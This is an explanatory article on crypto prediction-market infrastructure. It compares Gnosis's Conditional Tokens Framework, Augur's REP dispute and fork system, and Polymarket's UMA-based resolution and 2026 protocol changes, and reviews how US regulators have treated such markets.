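# Gnosis and forecasting infrastructure: its place beside Augur, Polymarket and Metaculus

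## Gnosis, Augur and who decides a market's outcome

Gnosis is a software organisation that began in 2015 as a prediction-market project on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers, on which people can run programs as well as hold money. Gnosis no longer runs a prediction market for the public, but other groups have built theirs on its code. The best known of these is Polymarket, a site where people trade on elections, wars, sports and crypto prices. Metaculus is a website where users post probabilities without betting money, and it combines these into one forecast per question.

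In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Suppose a token that pays $1 if a certain candidate wins, and nothing if she loses, trades at $0.60. A trader who thinks she has a 70% chance expects the token to pay $0.70 on average, so he expects to gain about $0.10 by buying it. A trader who thinks she has a 50% chance would instead buy a No token, which costs about $0.40 and is worth $0.50 to him. Their orders move the price until the money on the two sides balances, so an observer can read $0.60 as a 60% chance. This reading is approximate, because fees and the cost of tying up money for months also shift the price, and because some people trade for insurance. Fortune (2018) gave the example of a soybean farmer who bets that trade talks will fail, to recoup part of his losses if they do.

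In an ordinary betting business, the operator holds the stakes, keeps the ledger and declares the winner. Crypto projects give the first two jobs to a smart contract, a blockchain program that holds money and pays it out by coded rules. If Alice pays $0.70 for a Yes token and Bob pays $0.30 for the matching No token, the contract locks the whole dollar as collateral, so the money to pay the winner is set aside before the event happens.

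Declaring the winner is harder, because a smart contract can only use data already on the blockchain. Some person, vote or program, called an oracle, has to supply the result, and whoever controls the oracle decides who receives the collateral. Gnosis and Augur, the two early Ethereum projects in this field, handled this problem in nearly opposite ways.

### Gnosis moves from betting to infrastructure

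Gnosis started inside Consensys, an Ethereum software company, and raised about $12.5 million in April 2017 by selling its GNO token. It tested its markets publicly on Olympia, where people traded with play tokens. It also wrote the Conditional Tokens Framework (CTF), an open-source contract that splits collateral into outcome tokens, each of which pays out if a particular outcome occurs. By July 2020, according to The Defiant's *The History of Crypto Prediction Markets*, Gnosis had stopped running its consumer site, and DXdao, a community-run collective, was using Gnosis's technology to build a market called Omen. In a tenth-anniversary history, Gnosis (2025) calls Omen "our own platform", a description that fits Omen's code better than its operation.

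Most of what Gnosis is now known for has little to do with forecasting. Safe is a wallet that holds assets under a smart contract's rules, and Gnosis said it secured over $100 billion in 2025. CoW Swap is an interface for exchanging tokens, built on a trading protocol Gnosis launched in April 2020. Gnosis Chain, a cheaper blockchain compatible with Ethereum, was created in 2021 when Gnosis merged with a network called xDai. Gnosis Pay, a payment card that draws on the user's own crypto wallet, followed in 2023.

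Co-founder Friederike Ernst told The Defiant that the team put infrastructure first when it built the CTF in 2017 and 2018 because blockchain applications were clumsy to use, moving money on and off the chain was hard, and regulation of such products was unclear. So the team worked on standards, custody and trading mechanisms that would make consumer markets viable later. She added that the usual account of Polymarket's success suffers from survivorship bias, since many teams built on the CTF and failed.

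Her reasons fit what happened to the competition, but she is a founder and gave them after Polymarket had succeeded. Gnosis kept a consumer site going for some time after the period she describes, so "infrastructure first" is probably a better description of where the effort went than of a plan. Gnosis could also afford to wait. Co-founder Martin Köppelmann said in 2018 that it would not need to touch its reserve of about 200,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, for five to seven years.

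### How Augur's token holders settle a dispute

Joey Krug, Jack Peterson and Jeremy Gardner founded Augur in 2014, raised about $5.5 million in a 2015 token sale, and launched in July 2018. They built the whole system at once, so that anyone could open a market, trade in it, and have it settled without a company in charge. The developers gave themselves no power to spend users' funds, cancel trades or decide outcomes. Outcomes are decided by the holders of a token called Reputation, or REP. Traders don't need REP, but its holders stake it on the outcome they report as true and earn a share of the platform's fees for doing so.

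The project's white paper, *Augur* (2015), which the developers have revised several times, describes the procedure. Whoever creates a market names a designated reporter and posts a bond. After the event, the reporter has three days in the earlier design, or 24 hours in version 2.0, to stake REP on an outcome. If the reporter misses the deadline, anyone else may report, and receives the forfeited bond if the report is correct. The reported outcome is tentative. In the dispute round that follows, REP holders who think it is false can pool their tokens behind another outcome. If they fill the required bond, their outcome becomes the tentative one and a new round begins. If nobody fills a bond in time, the tentative outcome is final.

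The bond is *B* = 2*A* − 3*S*, where *A* is all the REP staked on the market so far and *S* is the part already staked on the outcome the challenger favours. Suppose the first report puts 100 REP on Yes. A challenger who favours No must stake 2 × 100 − 3 × 0 = 200 REP. The total staked is then 300 REP, of which 100 is on Yes, so anyone who wants to restore Yes must add 2 × 300 − 3 × 100 = 300 REP.

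| Step | REP added | Total on Yes | Total on No | Tentative outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 100 on Yes | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| First dispute | 200 on No | 100 | 200 | No |
| Second dispute | 300 on Yes | 400 | 200 | Yes |
| Third dispute | 600 on No | 400 | 800 | No |

The formula sizes each bond so that filling it leaves the new leading outcome with exactly two thirds of the staked REP. If the market ends there, the losing third goes to the winners, who gain one REP for every two they staked. This 50% return gives anyone a reason to correct a false report. Version 2.0 of *Augur* destroys a fifth of the forfeited stake, which lowers the return to 40%.

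From the third dispute on, each bond in this example is double the one before. The twelfth would be 307,200 REP, above the 275,000 REP (2.5% of the 11 million total) at which Augur stops taking bonds and forks. A fork splits REP into separate versions, one for each possible outcome, each in its own "universe". Holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens into one universe, and they cannot move them back. The market settles on the outcome whose universe receives the most REP. Every other unsettled market waits in the meantime. The developers call forking "the nuclear option" and want the threat of a fork to keep reporters honest, so that forks almost never happen.

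The threat works only if lying costs more than it earns. The most an attacker could gain is all the money locked in Augur's unsettled markets, plus the money in outside markets that copy Augur's results without paying its fees. To win the fork she must move more REP into the false universe than honest holders move into the true one. That REP then becomes worthless, the developers argue, because nobody will trade where reporters have lied. If honest holders move half of all REP, the attack costs her half of REP's total market value. The developers allow for outside bets up to half the size of Augur's own, so lying loses money when

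½ × (market value of all REP) > 1.5 × (money locked in Augur's markets).

All REP together must be worth more than three times the open bets. Version 2.0 has a target of five times and adjusts the fee on payouts each week to reach it. The fee starts at 1% and can rise to 33.3%. A higher fee should raise the price of REP or discourage new bets.

Fortune put the total value of REP at $377.3 million at the launch in 2018, enough under the threefold rule to cover bets of about $126 million. But the guarantee depends on its assumptions, including that honest holders will take part in a fork. Nobody can measure the outside bets, and the developers concede that this means no oracle can be proved safe. Betting before a big match can also grow too quickly for a weekly fee adjustment to keep up. A market creator can name her own website as the official source and change what it reports between rounds,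 so that some honest reporters lose money however the market ends.

### Why Augur lost its users

The difficulty and expense of using Augur, rather than the mechanism, probably drove most people away. The first version required users to download a desktop program that ran a full Ethereum node, a copy of the blockchain that they had to maintain. One developer, Zane Hauffman, recalled hours spent just connecting, and found Omen "at least usable". Alchemy, a company that later supplied Augur with infrastructure, wrote that the free node service Augur launched with was slow and often returned wrong data, and that the project spent months recovering. Alchemy had a product to sell, but its complaint matches Hauffman's. Users also had to pay Ethereum's transaction fees.

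Settlement was slow even when nobody disagreed. Under the earlier rules, a market could wait three days for a report, up to a week for the next reporting window to open, and another week for the dispute round to end. Bets were also in ether, so anyone who bet on an election months away was also betting on the price of ether. Augur's second version addressed both problems by cutting the first dispute round to 24 hours and using Dai, a token designed to hold its value at one dollar. The Block's *Augur sets launch date for v2 of its decentralized prediction market* (2020) gave the launch date as 28 July 2020.

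Thin trading remained a problem. Augur let users open a market on anything, which likely spread a small number of traders over many order books, and a price means little if nobody is ready to buy or sell at it. Polymarket later matched orders off the blockchain and settled them on Polygon, a cheaper network, and it had a simpler website.

Locked funds in both older projects peaked in August 2020, at over $85 million for Gnosis and over $13 million for Augur, according to DefiLlama figures cited by The Defiant. These figures measure the value of crypto held in each project's contracts, not trading volume. Bets may not make up most of the Gnosis total, because its token-trading protocol had opened four months earlier. The Defiant doesn't separate bets from token-trading funds, so the figures don't show that Gnosis's prediction markets were six times the size of Augur's.

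Augur has come back since 2025, though not as a busy betting site. A new body, the Lituus Foundation, took over its development in March 2025. In January 2026 it announced an oracle that would serve other prediction markets instead of competing with them, as The Defiant reported in *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*. A separate group of supporters wanted to test the old system. In October 2025 The Defiant described their plan to create a market and dispute it until it caused a fork, partly to remove inactive REP holders. By then the old interface no longer loaded properly, and REP had lost over 99% of its peak value.

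The fork went ahead in 2026 over a market about NASA's Artemis II moon mission, and participants named it the Moon Fork. The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets' Biggest Unanswered Question*, a syndicated piece with a promotional tone, presents it as a test under real economic conditions. That seems generous, because people who start a fork on purpose can learn whether the contracts work and whether holders take part, but much less about what happens when someone stands to gain millions from a false answer. On 31 August 2026 FX Empire's *AUGUR* page listed a token named REPV2_YES_1 at about $0.84, which suggests that REP from the Yes universe now trades. Even if all 11 million REP had moved there, they would be worth about $9 million at that price, and the threefold rule would cover only about $3 million of bets.

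### Polymarket's use of UMA

Gnosis's CTF lets the creator of a question choose who decides its outcome. The creator names a blockchain address as the oracle, and the CTF accepts the result sent from that address, which can belong to a person, a committee or another contract. This made the CTF easy to reuse, but every market built on it needed an outside oracle.

Polymarket's international platform uses UMA, a separate project with its own token and voters. UMA runs what it calls an optimistic oracle, in which a proposed answer stands unless someone objects. Under Polymarket's published rules, a proposer picks the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Others have two hours to dispute the outcome by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market pays out. A first dispute leads to a second proposal. If someone disputes that too, the parties debate for a day or two on UMA's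 Discord server, and UMA's token holders then vote for about 48 hours. A disputed market takes four to six days in all, while a dispute on Augur can run for months. Polymarket's *Resolution*, a documentation page from May 2026, adds that the winner of a dispute gets the bond back plus half of the loser's.

Polymarket settles some markets without a vote. For bets on whether a price will rise or fall over a set period, it compares an average price taken at the start with one taken at the end, both from Chainlink, a network that supplies price data.

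A dispute in June 2026 tested the voting system on a harder kind of question. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported on a market over a peace deal with Iran. The contract required a "permanent" peace, but the parties had reached an interim agreement, so people could agree on the facts of the agreement and still disagree about how to settle the bet.

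Against $345 million, a $750 bond does little except discourage careless proposals. Protection has to come from the final vote, but Polymarket's published rules don't stop UMA holders from voting on markets in which they have money. The Defiant describes UMA's resolutions as frequently controversial and often favouring large holders over ordinary traders. Augur would have made each further challenge more expensive and eventually forced every REP holder to choose a side, but this probably would not have helped much here. Its deterrent depends on traders being able to tell the true universe from the false one, and they could not agree on what counted as "permanent". Augur has an Invalid outcome for ambiguous wording, which under its earlier rules paid every share equally, and UMA's voters can also choose an even split in rare cases. The CTF lets a market's creator choose the oracle, but the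 chosen oracle would have faced the same argument. Polymarket can publish a clarification after trading has begun, but its rules don't allow it to change the question's fundamental intent, so most of the effort to define a word like "permanent" has to come before anyone trades.

UMA and Polymarket have made the system less open. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reported that UMA's voters had approved a contract that lets only whitelisted users propose answers, in order to reduce premature and mistaken proposals. Polymarket's documentation still describes proposing as open to anyone. Polymarket Guide's *What Changed?* argues against the change, saying that much of the debate now takes place before a proposal, in minutes or hours instead of days, and that voters may treat the result of that debate as precedent if a dispute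 follows.

The newest contracts, part of Polymarket Protocol V2, continue in that direction. V2 is Polymarket's own replacement for the CTF, and the security firm OpenZeppelin audited UMA's part of the contracts in July 2026. Polymarket registers a question and its rules. Software run by UMA's team then opens the request to the oracle and sets the bond and the length of the challenge window. If the window closes without a dispute, an approved resolver must settle the request before the market can pay out. As before, a first dispute opens a new request, and contested answers go to UMA's voters. The auditors found no critical or high-severity flaws, but they assumed that everyone with special permissions acts honestly. They also noted that the code does not limit how long a question may stay unresolved, and that a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can settle a market directly.

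A contract above this, named OracleAggregator, takes results from several reporting modules and passes the final result to the relevant market, according to Polymarket. This makes UMA one of several suppliers and gives Polymarket much of the freedom Gnosis had built into the CTF to choose an oracle.

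## Conditional tokens and how far Polymarket still depends on them

A prediction market needs an oracle to report the result and a separate system to record who owns each side, hold the money and pay the winners. Until 2026, the Conditional Tokens Framework (CTF) was that system for every market on Polymarket's international platform.

The CTF issues conditional tokens, whose value depends on the answer to a question that an oracle will settle. The Yes and No tokens of an ordinary market are the simplest kind. The CTF can also issue tokens that depend on several questions at once. Gnosis designed the CTF mainly for these multi-question tokens, but Polymarket never used them.

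### From a question to a payout

Before tokens can exist, someone has to prepare a condition by giving the contract the oracle's blockchain address, an identifier for the question, and the number of possible outcomes, up to 256. The contract doesn't process the question's text. According to Gnosis' *Developer Guide*, the identifier can point to a document that spells out the question, but the websites that use the contract have to interpret it.

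Suppose the question is whether a parliament will pass a bill this year. Dana pays $100 into the contract and splits it into 100 Yes tokens and 100 No tokens. She hasn't taken a side yet, because the full set pays $100 whatever happens. If she expects the bill to pass, she can sell her 100 No tokens at $0.40 each, which leaves her with 100 Yes tokens at a net cost of $60. If she changes her mind before selling, she can merge equal numbers of Yes and No tokens back into dollars.

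Once the answer is known, the oracle reports what fraction of a dollar each outcome pays, and holders redeem their tokens. The fractions must add up to one. If the bill passes, Dana gets $100, and if it fails, the $100 goes to whoever bought the No tokens. The fractions can also fall between zero and one. For a score between 0 and 1,000, the contract can issue one token for the low end and one for the high end. If the score is 100, the low token pays $0.90 and the high token $0.10.

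Splitting and merging also keep the prices of Yes and No consistent with each other. If buyers are offering $0.62 for Yes and $0.41 for No, anyone can split $1, sell both tokens for $1.03 and keep 3 cents. These trades use up the high offers until the two prices add up to about $1. If sellers are instead asking $0.57 and $0.40, a trader can buy both for $0.97 and merge them for $1.

Fees let small gaps persist. Polymarket's *Migrating to CLOB V2*, a guide to its April 2026 order-book upgrade, gives the fee for accepting someone else's offer as the number of tokens × a rate × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the price. Since November 2026, Polymarket has charged a rate of 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the subject, and no fee on geopolitics. At the higher rate, selling one Yes at $0.62 and one No at $0.41 incurs about 2.4 cents in fees, leaving 0.6 cents of the 3-cent gain.

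Most traders leave the splitting to Polymarket's exchange. When a bid for Yes and a bid for No add up to $1, the exchange splits the dollar and gives each buyer a token. When two people sell opposite tokens at prices that add up to $1, it merges the tokens and pays out the dollar. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) describes both kinds of match.

### Positions inside positions

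The CTF keeps the tokens of all its markets in one contract, so each kind of token needs its own identifier. The contract computes these identifiers with hash functions, which turn any data into a fixed-length number that serves as a fingerprint.

1. The condition identifier is a hash of the oracle's address, the question identifier and the number of outcomes. The same question with a different oracle is therefore a different condition.
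2. The collection identifier stands for one or more outcomes of that condition. If the outcomes are Alice, Bob and Carol, the contract writes Alice as 001, Bob as 010, Carol as 100, and "Alice or Bob" as 011. It hashes this code together with the condition identifier and converts the result into a point on an elliptic curve, a curve on which any two points can be added to give a third.
3. The position identifier is a hash of the collection identifier and the address of the collateral token. This is the number under which the contract records each person's balance.

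The second step uses a curve because of nesting. *Motivation*, a page in Gnosis's CTF documentation, uses two questions as an example: which of Alice, Bob and Carol will be chosen, and whether a score will be high or low. Suppose a trader wants a token that pays only if Alice is chosen and the score is high. In Augur and the first version of Gnosis's contracts, she could get one by using one market's outcome tokens as collateral in another, as *Changes from Version 1.x* describes. She would split dollars into Alice, Bob and Carol tokens, then split the Alice tokens into Alice-High and Alice-Low.

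Another trader might start with the score and then split his High tokens by candidate. His High-Alice token would pay in the same circumstances as the first trader's Alice-High token, but the contracts treated them as unrelated. The six combinations of a candidate and a score could exist as twelve tokens, so two people who wanted to trade the same bet might not find each other. The order of splitting also affected when traders could redeem their tokens. If Alice was chosen before anyone knew the score, he could exchange High-Alice for a plain High token, while the first trader had to wait for the score.

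The CTF computes the identifier for a combined position by adding the two points on the curve. Addition gives the same result in either order, so both traders end up with the same token. Gnosis warns that simpler ways of combining the numbers would let an attacker search for different combinations with the same identifier and possibly claim collateral that belongs to others. The security firm ChainSecurity found that people can exploit the curve to create unlimited amounts of certain tokens, but these are worthless, and it did not consider them a security risk.

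Nested tokens let an observer work out conditional probabilities. Suppose an Alice token trades at $0.40 and a token for "Alice and high" trades at $0.10. Then

P(high, given Alice) = P(Alice and high) ÷ P(Alice) = 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 25%.

To see why, suppose someone buys one "Alice and high" token with a quarter of an Alice token, which is also worth $0.10. If Alice isn't chosen, both are worthless and the bet is effectively cancelled. If she is chosen, the buyer has paid $0.25 for a token that pays $1 if the score is high. The 25% therefore applies only to the case in which Alice is chosen, and it doesn't show that choosing her would cause a low score.

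The calculation is also sensitive to small price errors when the first event is unlikely. If the Alice token costs $0.04 and the combined token $0.01, a one-cent rise in the combined token's price moves the implied probability from 25% to 50%. Prices on a thinly traded market can easily be off by a cent.

### The part of the CTF that Polymarket used

Splitting tokens in the Conditional Tokens Framework (CTF) requires the identifier of the parent collection, which is zero when the split starts from plain collateral. Polymarket's markets had two outcomes each, and the parent was always zero. Polymarket used the CTF to issue Yes and No tokens and pay the winners, but did not nest one condition inside another.

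Polymarket added its own order book and an adapter for events with several exclusive outcomes, such as an election between Alice, Bob and Carol, in which each candidate has a separate yes/no condition. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* (2024) describes the adapter as a contract between the exchange and the Conditional Tokens Framework (CTF), for groups of questions of which exactly one resolves to Yes. A No token on Alice pays if Bob or Carol wins, so it is worth the same as one Yes on Bob plus one Yes on Carol. The adapter lets a trader convert one into the other. A trader with a No on Alice and a No on Bob will receive $1, or $2 if Carol wins. He can exchange the pair for $1 now and a Yes on Carol, which frees money that would otherwise be locked until the election.

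The CTF couldn't make this exchange with three separate conditions, because it has no record that only one candidate can win. Polymarket's adapter used a substitute collateral token to get around this. But a single condition with three outcomes would have allowed the same exchange without an adapter. No on Alice would then be the "Bob or Carol" position, which the CTF can split into Bob and Carol. Polymarket probably preferred separate questions because yes-or-no questions are easier to put to an oracle, and because the CTF fixes the number of outcomes at the start, which makes it hard to add a late candidate.

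Neither the CTF nor the adapter can link two separately written questions. Saguillo and colleagues give the example of one market on who wins a football match and another on the winning margin. Suppose Yes on "Team A wins" costs $0.50 and No on "Team A wins by at least two goals" costs $0.45. These prices imply a 50% chance that Team A wins but a 55% chance that it wins by at least two goals, which is impossible. A trader who buys both tokens pays $0.95 and gets back $1, or $2 if Team A wins by exactly one goal.

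The study covered markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. It looked for inconsistent prices within single markets and between pairs of markets. Checking every combination of outcomes was impractical, so the researchers first narrowed the pairs by date and topic. They then used a language model to find logical links in the wording of the questions, and had experts check its work. They estimated from blockchain trading records that people had made about $40 million from both kinds of inconsistency.

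That is about 1% of the $3.7 billion that people traded on Polymarket during the 2024 elections alone, and so a small share of a full year's trading. The profits also carried risk, since a trader has to make the purchases separately and may complete one but miss the other. The estimate doesn't measure how wrong a typical price was, but someone who reads probabilities from several related markets can't assume they are consistent.

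### Two ledgers by the end of 2026

Polymarket made two large changes in 2026 and called both V2. The first, CLOB V2, upgraded the central limit order book, the list of offers to buy and sell. On 28 April Polymarket stopped trading for about an hour, cancelled all open orders, and replaced its exchange contracts and matching software. It also replaced its collateral, USDC.e, with its own token, pUSD. Both tokens track the dollar.

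The outcome tokens stayed in the CTF. Every CTF position identifier depends on the collateral's address, so switching the CTF to pUSD would have required a new token for every outcome. This is probably why Polymarket uses adapters that convert between pUSD and the collateral inside the CTF. PolyNode's *V2 migration*, a software vendor's guide from that spring, went further, claiming that Polymarket could not replace the CTF without voiding open positions.

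Within a few months Polymarket was building on a new system, which it called the Positions Framework. Polymarket's documentation page *Combinatorial Positions*, online by July, describes combos, which are bets on several events at once. The Yes side of a combo pays only if every part of the bet comes true, and the No side pays if any part fails. Polymarket put combos on the new system even though Gnosis had designed the CTF for bets of this kind.

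Polymarket may have made this choice because the CTF needs several tokens for the No side of a combo. In the CTF, a bet that three things will all happen fits into one nested token. But a nested token can only join different conditions with "and", so the opposite bet takes three tokens: one for the first thing failing, one for the first happening and the second failing, and one for the first two happening and the third failing. The No side of a ten-part combo would take ten. Polymarket's system has one token for each side, so traders can buy and sell a combo like any other yes/no market.

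By December the new system covered ordinary markets as well. Polymarket now records balances for CTF markets in Gnosis's contract and balances for Polymarket Protocol V2 markets in its own PositionManager. Traders will notice little difference, because 1 pUSD backs one Yes and one No in both, but developers have more to do. NautilusTrader's *Polymarket*, a guide for users of an automated trading program, explains that the software has to check which protocol a market uses before it can sign an order, and that permissions a user granted for the CTF don't carry over.

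| | CTF markets | Protocol V2 markets |
|---|---|---|
| Contract that holds balances | Gnosis's ConditionalTokens | Polymarket's PositionManager |
| Token identifier | A hash | A number with separate fields for the type of market, the condition and the outcome |
| Events with several exclusive outcomes | Polymarket's adapter | A built-in module |
| Combos | None | A built-in module |
| Exchange contract | CTF Exchange or Neg Risk CTF Exchange | ExchangeV3 |

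Holders of CTF positions can move them to PositionManager only after Polymarket has registered the condition or event. Polymarket's descriptions of the two ledgers don't include its reasons for the change or each ledger's share of markets and trading. Both ledgers are on a public blockchain, so an outsider could measure those shares.

Polymarket US is a conventional exchange whose trades go through a clearing house, a company that holds customers' money and guarantees payment on each contract. The contracts are entries in that company's books, not blockchain tokens, so none of the exchange's $14.77 billion volume in October 2026 should have used the CTF. This figure counts every contract at its full payout value, so a purchase at $0.10 adds $1 to the total. The Defiant's *Polymarket unveils collateral token to replace bridged USDC* put Polymarket's volume in March 2026 at just over $10 billion,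 a record at the time. The two figures may not count trades in the same way, but a large part of Polymarket's business now seems not to use Gnosis's code.

### Does Polymarket rest on Gnosis?

Polymarket certainly used Gnosis's code, both the CTF and the Safe wallets that served as some customers' accounts. NautilusTrader lists Safe wallets as a legacy type, and Polymarket has used a different kind of wallet for new accounts since 4 May 2026.

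It is less clear how much work the CTF saved. As a new company in 2020, Polymarket could use a working contract instead of writing its own to hold customers' money, which probably helped a good deal. But a contract that only handles yes/no questions is much simpler than the full CTF, and Polymarket still had to build the exchange, the adapter and the website, and attract traders.

Ernst pointed out that the other teams that built on the CTF failed. Since Polymarket's competitors could use the same contract for free, this suggests that something else made the difference. The code may still have been useful to Polymarket, because it could have helped all the teams equally.

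The claim that the CTF was hard to replace has held up worst. PolyNode was right that Polymarket couldn't simply replace the contract behind tokens that people already held. Polymarket got around this by opening a second ledger and letting holders move their tokens to it. The change was laborious, particularly for outside developers, but Polymarket had both ledgers running within eight months of the CLOB V2 upgrade. Gnosis's contract will still be needed until holders have redeemed or moved the remaining CTF tokens.

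## How US law has treated crypto prediction markets

In the United States, a company that offers event contracts to the general public must run an exchange registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. This rule is easy to apply to a company with a website and customers, but much harder to apply to a program like Augur, which keeps taking bets whether or not its developers are still involved.

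### Event contracts, swaps and registered exchanges

An event contract pays out based on whether, or to what extent, an event happens. The Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces, doesn't define the term, but event contracts usually come under the Act as swaps. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress defined swaps broadly to include any agreement for a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A Yes token on a presidential election seems to fit, since the payment depends on the result, which affects taxes and trade.

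The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule proposal from June, explains why the public must trade these contracts on a registered exchange, formally a designated contract market. The Commodity Exchange Act has required this for futures since 1974, and in 2010 Congress extended the requirement to swaps, except for trades between large, mostly institutional investors. A registered exchange must watch for abuse, enforce its contracts' terms, and list only contracts that people can't easily manipulate. An unregistered site therefore breaks the law even if every trade on it is honest and it always pays the winners. CFTC staff have occasionally made exceptions, such as letting the University of Iowa run a small research market in the 1990s.

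These rules largely don't apply to Metaculus because its users stake nothing. Someone who posts a 70% forecast doesn't buy anything and isn't owed anything if the event happens, so the forecast involves no payment that could make it a swap. This is an inference from the definition, not a CFTC ruling. It is less certain for Metaculus's cash-prize tournaments, because a prize for accuracy depends on how events turn out. But entrants don't put up money, so a tournament looks more like a contest than a market.

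### Who is responsible for published code?

Brian Quintenz, then a CFTC commissioner, discussed this problem in a speech in October 2018, three months after Augur's launch. He described a hypothetical protocol, similar to Augur, on which anyone could create and trade event contracts without a company in the middle. Speaking for himself and not the agency, he suggested asking whether the developers could reasonably foresee, when they wrote the code, that Americans would likely use it to break CFTC rules. If they could, the agency might charge them with aiding those violations. In a primer on smart contracts the next month, CFTC staff made the more general point that putting a contract into code doesn't exempt it from the law.

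The CFTC went further in its case against Ooki DAO. The company bZeroX had built a protocol for leveraged crypto trading. In 2021 its founders handed control to a DAO, a group whose token holders vote on how to run the software, and presented this as protection from regulators. In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO, which it described as an association of the token holders who had voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, arguing that the Commodity Exchange Act gave no basis for making people liable because they had voted. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 the judge ruled by default, imposing a penalty of $643,542 and ordering the website shut. Because the ruling was by default, the case is a weak precedent on who counts as responsible.

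In September 2023 the CFTC settled with ZeroEx, a company whose position was closer to that of a toolmaker. ZeroEx had written a general protocol for exchanging tokens and ran a website, Matcha, that used it. Some of the tokens available on Matcha gave traders leverage, and ZeroEx paid $200,000 even though other firms had issued them. The CFTC's case was easier because ZeroEx ran the website as well as writing the code.

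Of the projects compared here, Polymarket is the simplest case, because it runs a site, chooses the questions and deals with customers. Augur's developers ran much less, but they published a complete betting market and could easily have foreseen that Americans would use it, which would have exposed them to liability under Quintenz's test. Augur's token holders might also have been liable, since they decide outcomes and share the fees. But the comparison with Ooki is imperfect, because reporting who won an election isn't the same as voting on how to run a trading business.

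Gnosis has the best defence because the CTF has no order book or website, and other people choose the questions, the oracle and the customers. But the CTF is less neutral than a word processor. It issues tokens that pay out on events, so Gnosis could certainly foresee that people would build prediction markets with it. It is harder to say whether Gnosis could foresee unlawful American ones, because people could also use the code with play money or for customers abroad.

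The CFTC appears never to have brought a case against Gnosis or Augur. This may have more to do with the small size of their markets than with the agency's view of the law. In a review of the June proposal, KPMG (2026) said that later rules may address, among other subjects, how the Act applies to blockchain-based prediction markets.

### Polymarket's settlement and return

In an order of 3 January 2022, the CFTC found that Polymarket, legally named Blockratize, had offered more than 900 event markets since June 2020 without registering. It classed the contracts as swaps. Polymarket's use of smart contracts made no difference because the company had created, hosted and resolved the markets. Polymarket paid $1.4 million, closed the markets that broke the rules and offered customers refunds. The CFTC said it had reduced the penalty because Polymarket cooperated.

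Polymarket then blocked US traders from its international platform, though some could get around the block by disguising their location. In November 2024, FBI agents searched the home of Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, during an investigation into whether the site was still taking American bets. The Justice Department and the CFTC ended their investigations in July 2025 without charges.

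That month Polymarket bought QCEX, which owned a registered exchange and a clearing house, for $112 million. The purchase gave Polymarket a licensed business without a new application, and the exchange, now called Polymarket US, began admitting traders in late 2025. The licence covers only that exchange, not Polymarket's main blockchain platform. In 2026 Polymarket tried to bring that platform back to the US too, and press reports described a new CFTC inquiry into the company. Its international site still blocks US traders.

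### The dispute between the CFTC and the states

Registration satisfies the CFTC, but many states don't accept that it exempts a company from their own gambling laws. States license sportsbooks, tax them and set age limits. A contract that pays $1 if a football team wins looks to a state regulator like a bet from an unlicensed bookmaker. The sums are large enough to matter to state budgets. Sports contracts reached about $6 billion in December 2025 alone, according to CFTC figures from the December rule cited in the investor newsletter *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026). Some analysts expect more than $1 trillion a year by 2030, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* noted in June.

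The CFTC argues that Congress already decided the question in 1974, when it gave the agency "exclusive jurisdiction" over futures on registered exchanges after decades in which states had applied their gambling laws to derivatives. A 2010 law extended this jurisdiction to swaps. The CFTC adds that Congress knew how to make exceptions, since it excluded onions and box-office receipts from the definition of a commodity but not sports. Another argument is practical, that a national exchange would struggle to run one order book under 50 sets of rules.

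The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with this reading in 2026 in *KalshiEX v. Flaherty*, a case between New Jersey and Kalshi, a registered exchange for event contracts. New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and New York filed its own suit in September.

In October the CFTC moved to write its position into its rules. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) described a rule that excludes licensed sportsbooks' bets from the definition of a swap and a proposal that would include event contracts in it. The proposal covers contracts on sports, politics and culture, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*.

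Critics think the CFTC is misreading its statute, and the October measures illustrate their main objection. If a swap is any payment that depends on an event with some economic consequence, then a $10 bet at a Las Vegas sportsbook is a swap too. Every such bet would have been illegal since Congress passed the 2010 law, because sportsbooks aren't registered exchanges. Hardly anyone believes Congress meant that. The CFTC avoids this result by exempting licensed sportsbooks, and it points out that a bookmaker usually sets the odds itself, while traders set the price on an exchange. That difference is real, but the disputed part of the definition concerns what the payment depends on, not who sets the price.

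The critics also point to a section of the Act that expressly overrides state gaming laws for certain transactions outside the CFTC's ordinary rules. They say Congress would have written a similar provision for sports contracts on exchanges if it had wanted to override state gaming laws there too. Both sides therefore argue that Congress would have said so explicitly if it had meant what the other side claims.

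The critics' case is strongest for sports contracts and weakest for contracts on inflation or interest rates, where the economic consequence is obvious. Election contracts are closer to the second group. The October proposal may not help the CFTC much in court, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that judges must decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency that enforces it. If the states win on sports contracts, Polymarket US could keep its federal licence and still have to leave some states or obtain gambling licences there.

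### The rules of November and December 2026

The CFTC approved two final rules within two weeks. The first, on 23 November, covers the data exchanges report on fully collateralised event contracts, where traders put up their maximum loss in advance. Since 2017 exchanges had skipped the usual swap reports, relying on letters in which CFTC staff promised not to recommend enforcement (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes event-contract reporting rule, ends no-action relief*, 2026). They will now report these contracts much as they report futures. The rule starts on 29 January 2027 and also requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). This should help the CFTC connect a suspicious trade with a person, which is often difficult with only a blockchain address.

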